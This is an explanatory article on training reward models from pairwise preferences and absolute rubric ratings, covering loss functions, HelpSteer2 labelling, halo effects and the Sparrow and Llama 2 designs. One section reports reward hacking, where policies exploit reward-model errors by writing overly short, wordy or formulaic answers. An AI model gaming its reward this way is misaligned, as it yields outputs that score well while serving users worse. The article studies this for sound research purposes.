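# Combining pairwise preferences with absolute rubric labels in reward model training

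## What comparisons and absolute labels each tell a reward model

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which should be higher for responses that people would judge better. Developers use reward models to train language models because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, and paying a person to judge every answer during training would cost too much. Most reward models learn from comparisons, in which a labeller reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Some developers also collect absolute labels, each of which applies to a single response. An absolute label might be a rating from 1 to 5 for an attribute such as correctness, or a yes or no on one item of a rubric (a written list of criteria). The two kinds of label carry different information, and researchers have tried several ways to train a single reward model on both.

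### How developers use the score

The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, describes the usual three steps. First, labellers wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Labellers then ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model on all the pairs in each ranking. Finally, OpenAI used a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), to adjust the language model, called the policy in this step, so that its answers earned higher scores from the reward model.

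OpenAI built the reward model from a language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. The company trained it on rankings by about 40 contractors, covering about 33,000 prompts. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models in the same study predicted their training labellers' choices about 72% of the time. That is probably close to the best a model could do with labels this noisy.

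Best-of-n sampling uses the same score without any further training. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This takes n times as much compute per answer, but it is simple, and researchers like it as a test because they can vary n freely.

### What a comparison leaves open

Nearly all of this work rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for contests between two players. Each player has a strength, and the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two strengths. In a reward model the "players" are responses. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x, y_c for the response the labeller chose and y_r for the one the labeller rejected. The model sets the probability of that choice at

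σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

and training minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over all comparisons:

−log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)).

If the two scores are equal, the predicted probability that the chosen response is preferred is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. A gap of 1 in favour of the chosen response gives a probability of 0.73 and a loss of 0.31, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95 and 0.05. Training therefore pushes the chosen response's score above the other's, and pushes hardest when the other response scores higher.

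Reward modeling borrows from sports ranking, but the two are less alike than they appear. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, contrast reward modeling with public chatbot rankings, where 130 models had an average of more than 26,000 comparisons each. A response in a reward model's training set is usually compared only once, so the reward model can score it, or any new response, only by learning which features of text tend to be preferred.

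Only the difference between two scores enters the loss. Suppose we add some number b(x) to the score of every response to prompt x. Then

(r(x, y_c) + b(x)) − (r(x, y_r) + b(x)) = r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r),

and the loss is exactly what it was. Scores of 2 and 1 give a preference probability of 0.73, and so do scores of 102 and 101, or −98 and −99. The added number may also differ from prompt to prompt, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out, so comparisons within prompts do not pin down how an answer to one prompt stands against an answer to another. A real reward model uses the same network for every prompt, and its scores will not wander quite this freely. But nothing in the loss holds them in place.

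Comparisons cannot show whether either response is good enough. If two answers to a medical question both recommend the wrong drug, a labeller might pick the one written more clearly. In the training data, this pair has the same form as a pair of excellent answers in which one is slightly better.

The missing constant b(x) does not matter in much practical work. Best-of-n sampling picks the top scorer for one prompt, and adding b(x) to all n candidates does not change which one is on top. It also does not change the optimal policy in reinforcement learning, since every response to the prompt gains the same amount. Sun and colleagues make the stronger claim that a reward model only has to order responses correctly, so any increasing transformation of the true reward will serve, which holds for best-of-n sampling but not for the usual form of RLHF. That form penalizes the policy for moving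 away from its starting point. The optimal policy then multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, so stretching the gaps between scores changes how far the policy moves even when the order stays the same.

The additive constant that comparisons leave undetermined matters when someone needs a threshold. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, studied hard prompts, where the best of n responses may only be the least bad. They found that best-of-n sampling returned more than twice as many unacceptable responses at n = 32 as at n = 1. To address this, they let labellers reject every response and gave this "outside option" a score of zero, so a positive score means a labeller would more likely accept the response than reject it. A threshold on this scale let the system decline to answer, which cut unacceptable outputs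 by 70% compared with ordinary best-of-n sampling. The experiments used film-review sentiment, a much narrower task than general conversation.

The constant also matters when developers combine several reward models, because the minimum or median of their scores is meaningless if each model has its own arbitrary zero. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls every pair's average towards zero. OpenAI had used a simpler correction for InstructGPT, shifting all scores so that the labellers' own example answers averaged zero. Both corrections set the zero by convention. The pair penalty pulls the average towards zero whether the two answers are terrible or excellent, and a single shift for the whole model cannot correct an offset that varies by prompt. Rho and Lee instead set their zero using new information from labellers.

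Comparing responses with a fixed reference answer can also give the reward a meaningful zero point, though that zero is only as meaningful as the reference. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) defines a response as "good" if it would be preferred to a chosen reference output for the same prompt. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) raises a more basic doubt. If people only ever reveal an order, it is unclear whether any true numerical reward exists behind it.

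### What an absolute label adds and what it loses

Ratings supply the missing level directly. Suppose labellers rate each response on K attributes, such as correctness, coherence and verbosity, as they did for the public dataset HelpSteer2. The ratings form a vector s = (s_1, …, s_K), and the reward model outputs a vector R(x, y) of the same length. Training by regression minimizes the squared error

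‖R(x, y) − s‖² = (R_1 − s_1)² + … + (R_K − s_K)².

If the labels are 4, 3 and 2 and the model predicts 3.5, 3 and 3, the squared error is 0.25 + 0 + 1 = 1.25. Adding 100 to every prediction raises this error to about 30,000 but leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged.

Reward models are usually trained on yes/no labels with cross-entropy loss. The model's score r becomes a probability σ(r) that the answer is "yes", and the loss is −log σ(r) when the label is yes and −log(1 − σ(r)) when it is no. A score of 2 means an 88% chance that the response meets the criterion, and a score of −2 means 12%. Similarly, for graded labels, the model assigns a probability to each grade, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the labeller's grade. The yes/no loss closely resembles the Bradley–Terry loss, but it applies σ to one response's score rather than to the difference between two responses'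 scores. Eisenstein and colleagues note that reward models trained on single-response labels, such as those for toxicity or factual accuracy, can be combined without any adjustment.

Absolute labels also record why a labeller judged a response good or bad. A comparison shows which response the labeller preferred, but not whether it was more accurate, more polite or just longer. Separate ratings, such as 2 for correctness and 5 for coherence, are much more specific. For InstructGPT, OpenAI collected an overall rating from 1 to 7 and answers to eleven yes/no questions, including whether the response made things up, broke a constraint in the instruction or gave harmful advice. It used these labels to evaluate the finished models and trained the reward model on rankings. The quality of absolute labels depends on how well labellers can apply the criteria. OpenAI at first asked whether an output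 was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because labellers had to speculate too much about how someone would use the text.

Absolute labels can miss differences in quality that a comparison would record. If two responses both get a 3, the regression loss is lowest when the model scores both of them 3, even if nearly every reader would prefer the first. Finer scales have limited benefit. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a rater may have no idea whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two responses is more accurate. The regression loss also treats the scale as fixed, but labellers may use it differently, so one labeller's 3 can be another's 4. A comparison by a single labeller avoids this problem, because a strict labeller and a generous one can still agree on the order.

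Rating several attributes can separate responses that would tie on a single rating, such as two rated (3, 4, 2) and (3, 3, 2). But if one response is more correct and the other more concise, the ratings alone don't determine which is better overall. A labeller who compares the responses has already weighed correctness against conciseness, but the comparison doesn't record how.

Good attribute ratings are also scarce. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* that such ratings are hard to collect from people at scale, and that ratings from language models are often of low quality. Reward models trained only on ratings have therefore tended to score responses less accurately than those trained on large sets of comparisons. This is a major reason to train on both ratings and comparisons.

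### Reward hacking and how researchers measure it

A reward model only approximates human judgment, and a policy trained against it tends to exploit its errors. Reward hacking occurs when optimization raises the reward while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, summarization models tuned for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, presumably because a short summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong. Those tuned for general summary quality became too wordy, and assistants tuned for helpfulness fell into formulaic answer formats.

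Researchers measure overoptimization by comparing the proxy reward, which the policy optimizes, with a gold reward, which comes from a stronger judge that plays no part in the optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) established this method in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. As they optimized against a proxy, the gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Because the gold model has flaws of its own, this kind of experiment cannot detect flawed outputs that both models score highly.

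To compare runs, researchers also need a measure of how hard they have optimized. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy π and the starting policy π_0:

KL(π ‖ π_0) = the average, over responses y drawn from π, of log(π(y | x) / π_0(y | x)).

It is zero when the policies are identical and grows as the new policy favours responses that were once rare. For best-of-n sampling there is a convenient formula,

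KL ≈ log n − (n − 1)/n,

with natural logarithms. It gives 0 for n = 1, about 1.8 for n = 16 and about 5 for n = 405, which is why Zhang and colleagues vary n from 1 to 405 to cover divergences from 0 to 5. Many papers treat the formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is an upper bound. If a model has only two possible answers, each equally likely, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however large n becomes, while the formula grows without limit. The approximation is good when every single response is so improbable that the n samples almost never repeat, as is usually the case with long answers.

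Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward under best-of-n sampling follows d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the proxy model. The gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), and further optimization makes the answers worse. Reinforcement learning follows a different curve and needs far more KL divergence for the same gain. KL divergence is thus a fair way to compare two reward models under the same optimization method, but a poor way to compare best-of-n sampling with PPO.

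Collecting more comparisons postpones this problem, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons M, whichever is smaller. Taken at face value, this means that doubling the gain that the data can support requires raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. The law covers only comparisons, so it doesn't show how much a different kind of label could add.

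Optimization experiments take a lot of compute, so many papers report accuracy on a benchmark instead. The most common is *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), which has 2,985 prompts in four sections: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Each prompt comes with a chosen and a rejected response, which often differ in something checkable, such as a bug in a program. A reward model is right when it scores the chosen response higher, so guessing gets 50%. The successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), mostly tests whether the model scores one correct response above three incorrect ones, so guessing gets 25%. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. It also has a section on questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, where the gap in score between right and wrong answers should be larger than the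 gaps among the right ones.

These benchmarks measure how a model orders responses to the same prompt and, in the rainbow case, the size of the gaps between their scores. Adding b(x) to every score would leave the results unchanged, so the benchmarks cannot measure the one thing that absolute labels supply and comparisons lack. High accuracy also does not guarantee a good policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a negative correlation, among the top models, between RewardBench scores and results after RLHF. Malik and colleagues found that scores on their newer benchmark track best-of-n results well, but that with PPO a high-scoring reward model can still do badly if it was built on a different base model than the policy.

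Optimization experiments are a better test than leaderboards of whether absolute labels reduce reward hacking. Zhang and colleagues argue that a policy has more trouble using a trick to raise several attribute scores at once than to raise one overall score. But a trained model also produces the attribute scores, so they may have weaknesses of their own. It is also unclear whether absolute labels make a reward easier to interpret, because the network may compute an output named "correctness" largely from length or tone. Finally, the two kinds of label can conflict. A labeller may prefer the response with the lower ratings, and a network trained on both labels then has to fit opposing targets.

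## Collecting both kinds of label and checking that they agree

How developers collect ratings and comparisons affects how well the two kinds of label agree. The most useful public example of a dataset with both is HelpSteer2. NVIDIA released it in June 2024 with ratings only and added comparisons of the same responses later that year.

### How NVIDIA collected HelpSteer2

Over 95% of the prompts in *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) came from ShareGPT, a site where people post their ChatGPT conversations. NVIDIA generated two responses to each prompt, mostly with its own models, and about 1,000 labellers in the United States rated the responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each response. Each labeller rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other, because this had given better calibrated scores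 in NVIDIA's early tests. So even these absolute labels involve some comparison, since a labeller who has just read an excellent answer may mark the next one down.

To measure agreement, NVIDIA used the quadratic weighted form of Cohen's kappa:

kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between two labellers) / (average squared difference expected by chance).

Kappa is 1 when two labellers always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. Disagreements are weighted by the square of their size, so one between 0 and 4 counts 16 times as much as one between 0 and 1. For helpfulness, kappa started at a modest 0.465. NVIDIA and its contractor, Scale AI, then clarified the guidelines, removed labellers who often disagreed with the others, kept only the three most similar ratings of each response, and dropped the roughly 10% of samples where the ratings still differed too much.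 These steps raised kappa to 0.791 but discarded about half of all the ratings.

The same labellers made the comparisons (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, *HelpSteer2-Preference*, 2024). After rating both responses, each labeller chose the better one and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. NVIDIA recorded the choice as a number from −3 (first response much better) to 3 (second response much better). Labellers could reject both responses as invalid but could not declare a tie, because NVIDIA wanted them to look closely at small differences.

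NVIDIA took the three most similar answers for each pair and dropped the pair if they spanned more than 2 points. Answers of −3, −1, 2 and 3, for example, leave −1, 2 and 3, which span 4 points. This removed 10% of the pairs. NVIDIA also averaged the three answers, rounded to the nearest whole number, and dropped the 22% of pairs where the result was 0, as it is for −1, −1 and 1. That left 7,118 of the original 10,681 pairs. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw comparisons, 0.843 after the first filter and 0.878 after both.

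Much of this rise is automatic, because keeping the three closest answers and dropping the pairs where they conflict leaves data with more agreement. The raw figure is a better guide to how far two people agree about a pair of responses. The filtering seemed to help training, since a reward model trained on all the answers, without the spread filter, scored 92.3 on RewardBench instead of 93.7. But it also removes close and contested pairs, so ratings and comparisons will probably agree better in the filtered data than on the prompts that users write.

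### What the comparisons add to the ratings

The comparison scores correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings, even with the zero-preference pairs included. About 27% of pairs had equal helpfulness ratings, but labellers still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of these. So for roughly one pair in eight overall, the comparisons gave an order that the helpfulness ratings did not. Conversely, Wang and colleagues report no overall preference in 7.4% of the cases they describe as differing by a point or more. They think this is mostly because opposing preferences cancelled out in the average.

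Wang and colleagues conclude that comparisons separate responses more finely than ratings do. That is plausible, but NVIDIA's instructions may also explain some of the extra preferences. Labellers had to judge by instruction following first, then correctness, then formatting, then clarity. They could call a response "slightly better" only if the two did not differ in instruction following or correctness. If the responses tied in every respect, labellers had to choose the shorter one. Formatting is not one of the five rated attributes, and the tie-break depends only on length. A reward model trained on pairs decided by length could learn to favour brevity, which the developer may want but which adds no information about helpfulness.

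The labellers also gave both labels in one sitting. Someone who has just rated one response 4 and another 2 is unlikely to prefer the second. A labeller who misses a factual error while rating will probably miss it again when comparing, so the two labels will agree despite the mistake. The correlation of 0.90 is therefore probably near the top of what a developer can expect, and labels from different people or different days may agree less.

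### When people rate and compare separately

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected the two formats independently in *Peering Through Preferences*. People rated single responses from 1 to 7 and, as a separate task, chose the better of two responses or called them equal. The responses came from Alpaca-7B, a small early chat model. Bansal and colleagues converted the ratings into preferences, so that a 5 beats a 4, and checked them against the direct comparisons for 500 pairs. The two formats matched in only 40.6% of cases.

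| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: first better | Comparison: second better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Ratings: first higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Ratings: second higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The paper's headline figure of 60% disagreement overstates the conflict between the two formats, because in 45% of pairs one format gave a tie and the other did not. In 14.2% of pairs, the ratings favoured one response and the comparison favoured the other. Still, when both formats picked a winner, they disagreed about a third of the time.

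Some of this disagreement would arise between any two labellers, whatever the format. Bansal and colleagues measured how often one person's comparison matched the majority of three others, counting half a point when only one side said "equal", and got 62.7%. Scoring the table above in the same way gives 63.1%. Changing the format seems to reduce agreement about as much as changing the labeller. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a majority vote is steadier than one person's opinion, but much of the inconsistency appears to be ordinary noise.

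Noise may not explain all of the disagreement between ratings and comparisons. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people judged the results by comparison, the comparison-trained model raised the win rate against a reference model by 11.2 points and the rating-trained model raised it by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the gains were 4.3 points for the comparison-trained model and 5 for the rating-trained one. Each model did better than the other when judged in the format it was trained on, and random errors would not produce that pattern. But the 0.7-point difference under ratings is tiny for a test of 553 prompts. Perhaps comparisons produced the better reward model and the ratings were too coarse to show it.

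This study also differs from HelpSteer2 in ways other than collecting the two kinds of label separately. All the Alpaca responses to a prompt came from one model, and about 80% of ratings were above 4, so the responses in many pairs were close. HelpSteer2 always paired responses from two different sources. Only an experiment that varied just the timing could show how much it matters to collect both labels in one sitting.

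The choice of format has a clearer effect when language models are the judges. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested four open models in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* on pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions. They had another model rewrite the answer that the judge had rejected, making it more assertive, wordier or more flattering while keeping its content. The judge then switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when it compared the two directly, but in 9% when it scored each answer from 1 to 7.

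Part of that robustness could come from coarse scoring, because a judge that gives most answers the same score has few chances to switch. When two answers followed their instructions equally well, the absolute scores tied 85–93% of the time and the comparisons only 2–7%. But Tripathi and colleagues also tested a correct answer against an assertive one that broke some of its instructions. Absolute scoring kept identifying the correct answer while comparisons became much less accurate, which coarse scoring can't explain. This test covered only instruction following, and people may behave differently. Still, when developers get their comparisons from a language model, a conflict with the absolute labels may mean that style swayed the comparison rather than that the ratings missed a real difference.

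### When comparing beats scoring

Ratings from people do not contain everything that comparisons do, even though two ratings imply a comparison and a comparison does not imply any ratings. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) showed why in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* They ran seven tasks on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, with 100 workers for each. They randomly assigned some workers to give numbers, such as the distance between two cities, and others to say which of two quantities was larger.

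In all seven tasks, converting workers' numerical answers into comparisons produced more errors than asking for comparisons directly. For distances, the error rate was 46% with converted numbers and 17% with direct comparisons. For the areas of circles, the rates were 18% and 6%. People apparently don't compare two things by scoring each one and subtracting. The gap was much smaller for advertising taglines, perhaps the task most like judging a chatbot's answers. That task had no right answers, so Shah and colleagues counted disagreements between workers, which were 31% with converted numbers and 29% with direct comparisons.

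A comparison still gives only one bit of information, so Shah and colleagues worked out when its lower noise makes up for this. Suppose that d items have unknown qualities between −B and B, and that people give n labels, spread evenly. A rating is the item's true quality plus random noise with standard deviation σ_c. In a comparison, noise with standard deviation σ_o disturbs the difference between two qualities, and the labeller reports only its sign. With the best possible estimator, the worst-case squared error per item is

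σ_c² d/n for ratings, and

between 0.0008 h σ_o² d/n and (5/h²) σ_o² d/n for comparisons,

where h = Φ(2B/σ_o)(1 − Φ(2B/σ_o)) and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The factor h shrinks when the qualities differ greatly relative to the noise, because if one item always wins, further comparisons reveal little about the size of the gap.

Both errors are proportional to d/n, so which format is better depends on the noise levels and the spread of quality, not on the number of labels. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) reaches the same conclusion. The bounds are too loose to give a practical threshold. Since h is at most 1/4, they guarantee that comparisons do better only when ratings are at least about nine times as noisy, but a much smaller advantage was enough in the experiments. With five workers per format, comparisons gave about half the squared error of ratings for distances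 (0.168 against 0.330). Ratings did marginally better for counting spelling mistakes (0.350 against 0.358), where the two formats had similar error rates.

The theory also assumes that a chain of comparisons connects all the items, which is not true of HelpSteer2. Its comparisons form thousands of unconnected pairs, one per prompt, so only the ratings put all the responses on one scale. This is a good reason to collect some ratings even when people compare more reliably than they rate.

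### The halo effect in attribute ratings

Ratings on five attributes look like five separate pieces of information. But a labeller who likes a response overall may mark it up on everything, which psychologists call the halo effect. Wang and colleagues published these figures for HelpSteer2:

| Attribute | Kappa, first ratings | Kappa, final data | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.791 | 1 |
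| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.793 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.428 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.427 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.548 | 0.060 |

Correctness and helpfulness are nearly the same label. Either one accounts for 89% of the variance in the other (the square of their correlation), so a developer who pays for both gets little more information than from one alone.

This correlation does not prove a halo, since wrong answers are usually unhelpful. It was lower in the original HelpSteer dataset, at 0.85, and Wang and colleagues suggest that correctness came to matter more because nearly all the newer responses were coherent. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) defines halo more strictly, as correlation among a rater's scores beyond what the true qualities of the work explain. The published correlations cannot distinguish halo in this sense from a real relationship between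 the qualities.

The table contains one weak sign of a halo effect, in which a labeller's overall impression affects both the correctness and helpfulness scores. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.94, while two labellers' agreement about correctness had a kappa of only 0.79. We would expect this pattern from a halo effect, but kappa and correlation are different measures, and averaging over three labellers reduces noise in the ratings.

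Verbosity had almost no correlation with helpfulness. A halo effect has no obvious direction here, because a more verbose answer is not necessarily better or worse. Wang and colleagues see the low correlation as an advantage, since learning verbosity separately should help a model distinguish length from quality.

Length can still affect the other attributes. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), people perceived longer responses as more factual and informative (a coefficient of 0.09), while a measure of information density had almost no association with perceived factuality (0.01). Longer answers may contain more facts, so this isn't all error, but "factuality" labels may partly reflect length.

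Asking for one attribute at a time can reduce the halo effect. Sunkavalli tested 12 language models as essay graders and found that requesting each score in a separate call halved the excess correlation between scores. A check on the same grading scale found no credible excess of halo in the models over trained human graders, although an initial analysis had suggested that the models showed at least as much.

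### Human and model-written labels

Labels from language models cost far less than labels from people. Bansal and colleagues paid $150 for 24,600 ratings from GPT-3.5, or about 0.6 cents each, whereas NVIDIA needed three or more people per response and discarded half of their work. However, the terms of many commercial models forbid customers from using the outputs to develop competing models.

The evidence is mixed on whether human ratings train better reward models than a larger set of GPT-4 ratings. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on attribute ratings alone, using either 20,000 responses from HelpSteer2, rated by humans, or 240,000 from UltraFeedback, rated by GPT-4. With Gemma 2B, the human ratings gave the higher RewardBench score, 55.8 against 50.6, where random guessing scores 50. With the larger Mistral 7B, the GPT-4 ratings did better, 76.3 against 66.0. The same reversal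 appeared on a second benchmark, RM-Bench.

Neither result isolates the effect of having people write the labels, because the two datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and attributes. The Gemma result alone would suggest that human labels are more useful, since they did better with a twelfth of the data, but the Mistral result limits that claim. Perhaps only the larger model could make use of the larger dataset.

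RewardBench might favour GPT ratings, because part of its hard chat section takes GPT-4's judgements as correct, as Wang and colleagues point out. This can't explain much of the reversal, because with GPT ratings the Mistral model gained only 5 points in that section, compared with 24 in ordinary chat and 14 in safety.

Model-written ratings may also be too high or too low overall, a more basic problem that RewardBench can't detect either. Sunkavalli's 12 graders had similar correlations with human scores, from 0.47 to 0.56, but their average marks for the same essays differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Replacing a model with a newer version shifted the marks by up to 133 points. Averaging repeated calls made the scores more stable but no more accurate. Calibrating each model on 30 to 100 human-scored essays removed most of the error that calibration can correct.

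### Measuring disagreement before training

A developer can run a pilot study to check how well the two kinds of label agree. The following procedure combines methods from the studies above.

1. Draw about 500 pairs from the kind of prompts that the policy will face, including some with a known better answer. Have one group rate single responses and another group compare the pairs, with ties allowed and the order of the responses randomized. If 14% of pairs are reversals, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points with 500 pairs and 7 with 100.
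2. Have more people repeat a share of the labels in each format. This shows how often labellers disagree when the format stays the same. The pairs with known answers show which format makes fewer mistakes.
3. Before any filtering, convert the ratings into preferences and fill in a three-by-three table like the one above. Count reversals separately from pairs where only one format gives a tie.
4. Test what the comparisons contain that the ratings lack. One way is to fit the model P(first preferred) = σ(w_1Δ_1 + … + w_KΔ_K + vL), where Δ_k is the difference between the two responses' ratings on attribute k and L is the difference in length. If v is clearly different from zero, length predicts the comparisons even after the ratings are taken into account. The same test works for formatting.
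5. For a subset of responses, have labellers rate one attribute at a time, and compare the correlations between attributes with those from the ordinary procedure. A large drop points to a halo.
6. If a language model writes the ratings, calibrate it on responses that people have rated, and repeat this whenever the model changes.

The developer then needs to compare the reversals from step 3 with those from step 2. If two people reverse each other about as often within one format as across formats, the problem is mostly noise, and collecting more labels per response will help. If reversals are clearly more common across formats, people are judging different things when they rate and when they compare. More labels will then measure the conflict more precisely but won't resolve it, so the developer has to decide which judgement the reward should follow.

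## Choosing how to train on both kinds of label

Some developers train a separate model on each kind of label. Others train one model on both, either at the same time or one after the other. Most reward models have two parts, a backbone and a head. The backbone is a pretrained language model that turns a prompt and a response into a few thousand numbers called features. A head is a small output layer, usually linear, that turns the features into a score. A preference head learns from comparisons, and an attribute head learns from absolute labels for one attribute.

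### Separate models

DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), is an early example of training a separate model on each kind of label. Some people chose the best of several replies in a conversation. Others received one of 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice", tried to get the chatbot to break it, and recorded whether it did.

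DeepMind trained a preference model on the choices and a rule model on the recorded violations. The rule model's input is a conversation followed by the question of whether Sparrow obeyed a given rule, and training raises the probability of the answer, "Yes" or "No", that matches the label. Because the rule is part of the input, one model covers all 23 rules, and a developer could try it on a new rule without adding a head.

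To pick the best of several sampled replies, DeepMind combined the two models in the formula

R = σ(r − A) × (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n)^(1/n),

where r is the reply's preference score, A is the average preference score on held-out data, and p_i is the probability that the reply obeys rule i. The second factor is a geometric mean, which makes a single violation surprisingly cheap. Suppose the rule model gives a reply a 1% chance of obeying one of the 23 rules and a 100% chance of obeying the rest. The geometric mean is 0.82, so an almost certain violation costs the reply less than a fifth of its score. If its preference score is 1 above average, it gets 0.60 and beats an average reply that breaks no rules, which gets 0.50.

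For reinforcement learning, DeepMind added the two rewards instead of multiplying them. Their ranges differed, so it first subtracted each reward's running mean and divided by its running standard deviation. Both rewards were necessary. When DeepMind trained Sparrow on the preference reward alone, people liked its replies more but could get it to break the rules more often. Adding the rule reward reduced violations.

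Separate models are easy to maintain because each can have its own data, labellers and training schedule, and a developer can replace one without retraining the other. The main drawback is the overhead of running two large models on every response. DeepMind reduced it by freezing the lower 64 of the network's 80 layers so that the reward models and the policy could share them. A weak model can also make the combined score worse. When Zhang and colleagues averaged a comparison model with a separately trained attribute model, best-of-n sampling gave worse results than it did with the comparison model alone.

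### An extra loss beside the comparison loss

DeepMind also used absolute labels inside Sparrow's preference model. For replies that cited web pages, raters had marked whether the claims were plausible and whether the evidence supported them. DeepMind added heads to predict these labels and trained the model on the sum

α L_classification + (1 − α) L_comparison + β (r_1 + r_2 + …)²,

where α sets the balance between the two kinds of label and the last term keeps the scores centred on zero. Raters could also mark every reply as bad. In that case DeepMind added an imaginary reply with a score of zero and treated it as the winner, which pushed the real replies below zero. Rho and Lee's "outside option" of 2025 works in much the same way. DeepMind found that the classification loss and the imaginary reply both improved the preference model.

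Meta measured the effect of such an extra loss a year later, in *Llama 2* (2023). It trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two goals sometimes conflict. For the safety data, labellers chose the better response and also recorded which responses were safe. In 18% of pairs only the preferred response was safe, in 47% both were, and in 35% neither was. In the last two groups, which make up 82% of pairs, the comparison alone doesn't show whether the responses are safe. Meta left out pairs in which labellers had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, so the two kinds of label could not directly contradict each other.

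A simple way to add such labels is to apply the yes/no loss to the same score that the comparisons train. Suppose both responses are unsafe and the model scores the better one −1 and the other −3. The comparison loss is 0.13, and the two yes/no losses are 0.31 and 0.05. If we add 10 to both scores, the comparison loss stays at 0.13, but the yes/no losses rise to about 9 and 7. The model can satisfy both kinds of label because the comparison constrains only the gap between the two scores, which leaves the safety labels to set their level.

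| Meta's safety reward model | Comparisons only | With the safety loss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all pairs | 63.7% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy, preferred response safe and the other unsafe | 93.0% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, both safe | 56.0% | 56.9% |
| Accuracy, both unsafe | 59.5% | 59.9% |
| Unsafe responses with a score below zero | 73.0% | 90.4% |

The extra loss barely changed how the model ordered responses, but it greatly increased the share of unsafe responses that fell below the threshold. The last row overstates the method's benefit, though, because training on comparisons alone leaves the zero point arbitrary. Meta could probably have caught more unsafe responses with the comparison-only model by moving its threshold. A model that gave every response a negative score would catch 100% of them. A fair test would set each model's threshold to reject the same share of safe responses, then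 compare how many unsafe ones each catches.

Adding a second loss on the same score adds little overhead and suits a developer who needs a single reward with a usable zero point. It works less well for several attributes, because one score cannot be both high for correctness and low for verbosity.

### Ratings first, then comparisons

Wang and colleagues trained on the two kinds of label in HelpSteer2 in sequence. They first trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to predict the helpfulness ratings by regression, then continued training the same network on the comparisons.

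Because HelpSteer2's comparisons include a strength, Wang and colleagues could test three forms of the Bradley–Terry loss. Write Δ for the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, and m for the strength of the preference, from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better). The losses are

regular: −log σ(Δ),

margin: −log σ(Δ − m), and

scaled: −m log σ(Δ).

Meta had introduced the margin loss for Llama 2. It asks for a gap of at least about m between the two scores. The scaled loss has the same effect as repeating a pair m times in the training data. Wang and colleagues give these values:

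| Predicted gap Δ | Labelled strength m | Regular | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| −3 | 3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

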